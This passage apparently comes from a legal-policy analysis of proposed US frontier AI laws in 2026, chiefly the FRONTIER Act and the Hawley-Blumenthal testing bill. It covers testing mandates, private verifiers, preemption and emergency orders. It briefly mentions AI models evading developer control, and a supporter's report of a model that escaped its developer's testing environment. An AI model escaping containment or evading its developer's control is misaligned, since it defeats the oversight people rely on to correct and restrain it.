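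Judge Donovan Frank refused on September 4 to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and nearby states, put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). That order is no guide to frontier safety laws, because the Minnesota law bans certain images rather than requiring anyone to assess or report a risk.

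In both cases a company sued first and the federal government then supported it. A developer with a good constitutional claim against a state doesn't need the Justice Department to bring it. The department's support may still influence judges, as well as a state deciding whether its law is worth the cost of defending.

### Bills that failed and bills that passed

The order may have had more effect in state legislatures than in court. In *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, Ko and Stroud (2026) describe a Utah bill by Republican representative Doug Fiefia that would have imposed safety and transparency duties on AI developers. It won unanimous support in committee, then failed after federal officials and companies opposed it. Ko and Stroud also worked on an early Arizona proposal to label deceptive AI-generated media, and say interest in it stopped after the order.

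Ko and Stroud call this "managed federalism", in which states keep their formal power to legislate but hesitate to use it because they might lose money or face a lawsuit. In March 2026, the White House published a framework for legislation that used more respectful language about state powers and left out the threats to funding. Ko and Stroud are unimpressed because the framework did not withdraw the December order. They also worry that courts are poorly equipped to deal with this pressure on states. It resembles the coercion in *NFIB*, but a judge can't easily review a bill that a legislator decided not to introduce.

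The evidence for a broad effect is mixed. Utah is a good example of one, though the industry also opposed the bill there and nobody can say which objection decided the outcome. The Arizona proposal was at such an early stage that it might have died anyway. States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, some of them from Republicans, according to an analyst quoted by ABC News. Ko and Stroud reply that the number of bills matters less than whether states still regulate the developers themselves. Illinois is evidence against their argument on that measure. Its audit requirement applies directly to frontier developers and goes further than the California and New York laws, and it passed almost unanimously six months after the order. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said Illinois was "pretty independent" when asked about Trump's threat.

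Illinois can also resist federal pressure more easily than Utah, which has about a quarter of its population and whose Republican legislators had to oppose a president of their own party. If federal pressure works mainly on states like Utah, developers will still face the laws of the large states where most of their customers live, unless Congress passes an act overriding those laws.

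## September 2025 to late 2026: bills that would compel testing

Members of Congress have proposed such an act, and several of their bills would also require developers to submit to testing or outside assessment. The main bills place these duties on companies and do not require state officials to do anything.

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not deploy the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

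After the test, the department would give the developer a formal report on the risks, and the developer could release the model regardless of the results. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentator's blog post, still calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the penalty, and notes that it provides no new funding. Without new funding, the department could struggle to staff the red teams the bill requires, which must be as skilled as sophisticated attackers. If understaffing delayed a test for months, the developer could not be sure that it was free to launch in the meantime, because the bill doesn't define what it means to "participate".

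In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which relied on private assessors instead. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that large frontier developers would have had to hire a licensed independent verification organization every six months to check their compliance and judge whether they were managing catastrophic risks adequately. Government testing would have stayed voluntary. For three years, states could not have enforced laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat undercut the draft within days.

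On July 23, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), described it as part of the same framework.

| | Risk Evaluation Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
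| Who faces testing or assessment | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Large frontier developers | Large developers, with more for the very large |
| Who does it | The Department of Energy | Licensed IVOs | Private auditors and licensed IVOs |
| Main penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same, and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order |
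| State laws | No preemption | Three years' preemption of laws on model development | Preemption on three subjects, with no end date |
| Latest step | Referred to a Senate committee, September 2025 | Partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Referred to House committees, July 2026; summary of a revision, November 2026 |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan argues that voters backed limits on AI in the midterm elections and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. They will need to start again soon because this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and unfinished bills expire then.

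### What developers would have to do

The July text of the FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. Every company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model by the time it launches, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Large developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years, would also have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it. Very large developers, for which the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, would also need an IVO.

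These duties concern catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute in one of the ways the bill lists, such as evading its developer's control or giving help with a biological weapon beyond what is publicly available.

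The bill would require a company to explain in its framework how it assesses whether each model has a dangerous capability, but it does not specify a test. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements. A developer could hardly comply without testing whether its models can help with bioweapons, but the Under Secretary would decide by regulation whether a computer exercise is enough or a laboratory trial is needed.

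Congress's power over interstate commerce supports these testing requirements, as it supports compulsory chemical tests. Its application is least obvious for models that a company uses only in-house, which may never reach a customer. But a developer that uses such a model to build its next product is still engaged in economic activity.

The duty to publish is more open to a First Amendment challenge. A very large developer would have to post its IVO's report on its own website, with some redactions. The IVO would judge whether the developer had reduced a model's risks enough for the expected benefits to outweigh them. If the IVO decided it had not, the developer would have to publish another organisation's disputed opinion of its own product. The Ninth Circuit's November ruling on climate-risk reports would help a developer that objected. Congress could avoid the problem by having the government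 publish the report, which the Under Secretary would already have.

Auditors and IVOs would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The company could impose security rules, such as making auditors read sensitive documents on its premises. If it thought a demand was too broad, it could refuse and defend itself when the government sued for a penalty. But each day of refusal would count as a separate violation, so a company that lost after 60 days could owe $60 million. A judge might find that fines that large make the right to object useless, since *Patel* requires a chance for neutral review before a business faces punishment for refusing. Congress could pause the fines while a court considers a good-faith objection.

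To develop or operate a frontier model, large developers would also have to register each year, disclose their main owners and pay a fee. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a developer that files a complete statement and pays.

### Private assessors and the limits on delegation

An IVO would need a federal licence. To get one, it would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan setting out its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new models. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate.

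The IVO would then report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about any problems, and the IVO would then have another seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

A developer could object that Congress had handed public power to a private firm, which the private nondelegation doctrine limits. In the doctrine's leading case, *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the law let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and representatives of more than half of its miners jointly set maximum working hours for every mine. Similar agreements could set minimum wages within a district. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because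 the people given the power might have interests opposed to those of the businesses they controlled.

Congress passed a new coal law in 1937 under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the commission set the prices and supervised the boards.

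In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the same distinction to telephone subsidies. Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that supports service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private non-profit company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission uses its figures to set the charge. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had held that Congress's broad grant of power to the agency and the agency's reliance on the company were unconstitutional in combination, even if each might have been valid alone. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the agency kept the power to decide, and that combining two lawful delegations does not make them unlawful.

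The IVOs look much more like the non-profit company than the coal producers. They could not fine a developer or stop a release. A developer would break the law by failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or failing to answer its report, but the list of violations does not include ignoring its advice. The independence rules also address the complaint in *Carter* that businesses were controlling their rivals. A developer might argue that Congress gave the Under Secretary a vague standard, benefits that "outweigh" catastrophic risks, and that the Under Secretary then passed it on to private firms. The Court rejected a similar combined argument in 2025.

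The requirement that the Under Secretary write rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action" could still create a legal problem. If those rules made an IVO's recommendations binding as soon as it issued them, a private firm would be deciding what a developer must do. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that a private body that regulates stockbrokers probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. The safe course is to have an official review an IVO's recommendation before the developer must carry it out.

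### State attorneys general who choose to take part

Under the bill, a state attorney general "may opt in" to receive developers' incident reports and the IVOs' assessments. An attorney general who opts in could sue a developer for the same fines the federal government could seek. The state would normally have to notify the US Attorney General, who could join the case. If the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

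This clause satisfies the anti-commandeering doctrine because states opt in. If "may" became "shall", Congress would be ordering state lawyers to enforce a federal programme against private companies, as it ordered the sheriffs to check gun buyers. Even if one lawyer could do the work in an afternoon, a duty to read each report and reply within a month would probably fail.

The choice also addresses two of the concerns behind *Printz*. Voters who disliked a lawsuit against a popular AI company could blame the attorney general who decided to bring it. Although the President could not dismiss a state attorney general, the U.S. Attorney General could take over the dispute.

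A state legislature might forbid its attorney general from opting in, perhaps to save money. The bill does not cover that conflict. A state controls its own officers, so a court would probably uphold the legislature's decision.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that a company uses only internally. The Secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, but would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding with reasons, last 90 days, and be renewable only on a new finding.

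Due process is the main constraint here, and the bill satisfies most of its requirements. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days and get a decision within 30 days of asking. The Secretary would have to show the developer all the information he had relied on and prove that adequate evidence supported the order. Anthropic had none of these protections when the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026.

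Access to a judge would be weaker under the bill because only the federal trial court in Washington could hear a challenge, and it generally could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The Secretary could keep a model off the market for 45 days, compared with the 19 days that Anthropic's two models were unavailable. He could then let the order lapse and perhaps never have to defend his evidence in court.

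An exception covers claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution. It might not cover a developer's claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish it for criticising the government. A judge would probably still hear that claim, because in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) the Supreme Court required a very clear statement before it would read a statute as barring constitutional claims. If models are speech, the delay would also conflict with *Freedman*, which requires a prompt court decision. Congress could reduce both risks by letting a judge review any provisional order within, say, seven days.

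The bill would also restrain the executive. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. Under *Youngstown*, a president's power is weakest when he acts against a statute. But officials could try to avoid the limit by giving a different reason. If the bill had been law in June, the department might have said it was controlling exports of hacking technology, not preventing a disaster that would cause more than $1 billion of damage.

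A developer that defied an order could owe $10 million per violation per day. That may not deter the largest companies, since Anthropic's revenue was running at about $38 million a day in February 2026. Prison terms of up to ten years for anyone who wilfully violates an order would probably matter more.

### What states could no longer require

The preemption clause bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets.

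The clause should pass the test in *Murphy*. Its wording is addressed to states, as in the airline law, but it frees companies from state duties. The bill also imposes federal duties on the same subjects, so critics could not repeat their objection that the 2025 moratorium came with no federal scheme. States would keep their power over their own purchase and use of AI, which the House moratorium had threatened. They could also still pass general laws, protect children and regulate the companies that use AI models.

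Because of the word "new," California could argue that SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes old obligations and so survives. The sponsors' summary shows that they meant otherwise, but many judges give such documents little weight when they conflict with the text. If Congress wants to displace the three laws, it should name them in the statute.

The clause also protects more companies than the bill regulates. It covers anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties start at 10^26 operations. A company that trained a specialised biology model with a hundredth of that computing power would have no federal duties, and no state could make it publish its bioweapons tests. That is probably constitutional, because Congress may free companies from state rules without writing its own, but it leaves a gap in biology, where a small model might be dangerous.

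A loss in court could create a larger gap. The bill does not make preemption depend on the federal duties surviving, and judges usually keep the valid parts of a statute when they strike down the rest. If developers defeated the publication rules on First Amendment grounds, the bar on state rules, which has no end date, would probably remain.

California's training-data law would be safer from preemption under the FRONTIER Act than under the June draft. ArcaMax cites a document from Trahan's office stating that the draft would preempt the law. The FRONTIER Act covers training disclosures only when they relate to catastrophic risk, so xAI would still have to win its lawsuit to block the law.

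### The same bill with states doing the tests

Suppose Congress removed the IVOs and wrote this clause instead: "Each state in which a very large frontier developer has its headquarters shall assess that developer's models every six months and report to the Under Secretary."

Under *Printz*, a court would strike down a federal requirement that states assess AI developers. California would be the main state affected. It would not matter that the state could choose which agency did the work, that Congress covered the cost, or that the governor had asked for the job. The developer's duty to open its records might survive, because the ruling in *Printz* did not free gun dealers from their part of the scheme. The developer would then have to admit state assessors, even though the state would not have to send them.

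Suppose the clause instead read: "The Secretary shall pay $20 million a year to any such state that agrees to assess the developer's models under federal procedures. If the state does not agree, the developer shall retain an IVO." This version would be valid under *Dole*. The terms are clear, the money pays for the testing itself, and California would lose only the new grant by refusing. That grant is about 0.006% of the state's annual budget, too little to be coercive.

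Congress would also have to exempt state assessments from the bill's preemption clause. It would have to require developers to give state employees access too, since a grant agreement binds only the state that signs it.

Congress would have a harder time defending a threat to withhold unspent broadband money from a state that declined to test. Congress has the power to set conditions on grants, unlike the President in December 2025, but the late notice and the weak link between testing and broadband would still hurt its case.

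The same Californian scientists might run the same tests at the same company under either version. The first version is unconstitutional because the state could not refuse. The developer could not refuse under either, and the anti-commandeering doctrine would not exempt it from the tests.

The European Union can give orders both to AI companies and to its member governments. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when a company's documents are not enough to check its compliance or when the Commission is investigating systemic risks. It can demand access to the model through an interface or to the source code, but it must state its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine companies that refuse, with a maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever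 is higher. The Act also requires each member government to set up and fund authorities to enforce other parts of the law, an order that Congress could not give to California.

### Who should test, who pays, and what is left to the states

AI safety tests go out of date within months, and supporters of the FRONTIER Act think competing private assessors will keep up with the technology better than a fixed federal test. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard and letting licensed IVOs improve their methods, while allowing the government to revoke the licence of any IVO whose work fails.

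Developers might choose lenient assessors, because each developer would pick and pay its own IVO, much as banks picked and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before 2008. The bill would require rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report from Congress's auditors on whether IVOs remain independent. But it would also make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. A careless IVO would risk only its licence. If only two or three IVOs existed, the government might hesitate to revoke a licence, because very large developers would have nobody else to hire.

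The Hawley-Blumenthal bill avoids this conflict of interest by using government testers, who could also draw on classified knowledge of weapons. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Blumenthal argues that companies have rushed out products without basic testing and that a federal body should scrutinise them. His bill is better designed to produce good tests, if Congress pays for the staff, but its legal protections are much weaker. The department could demand a model's weights without explaining why it needed its own copy, and the bill has no procedure for challenging a request or rules for protecting trade secrets.

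Cost is a weak objection to assessing the largest companies. A very large developer has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, so a $20 million fee from an IVO would add only 0.6% to its annual spending. The staff time required may be a greater burden, especially if an IVO decides to report every month, but neither bill makes a developer wait for a favorable result before launching. The penalties are a heavier burden than the assessments, since one violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, about 22% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as very large.

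Some critics think the sponsors ask too little. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group considered the June draft inadequate for the dangers of advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption of state safeguards and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. The second complaint is partly right. The July text would let any member of the public, including an employee, confidentially report an incident to the Under Secretary, but it would not prohibit the company from firing that employee. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June draft included such a protection.

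The sponsors can argue for federal rules without distrusting the states. A supporter quoted by Rep. Lori Trahan's office cited an advanced model that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week, and argued that such incidents should not be kept secret. A federal reporting duty would apply wherever the developer was based. The bill's deadlines and audit requirements are also at least as strict as those of the three states.

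Illinois required audits when Congress had not, but under the bill states could no longer go further than federal law or respond first to a new danger within the three subjects. Congress could keep some of that freedom by copying the mining law in *Hodel*. A state could run its own audit programme if it met federal standards, and IVOs would do the audits in all other states. Such a clause would be constitutional for the same reason as the attorneys general's opt-in, because a state that did nothing would break no law.
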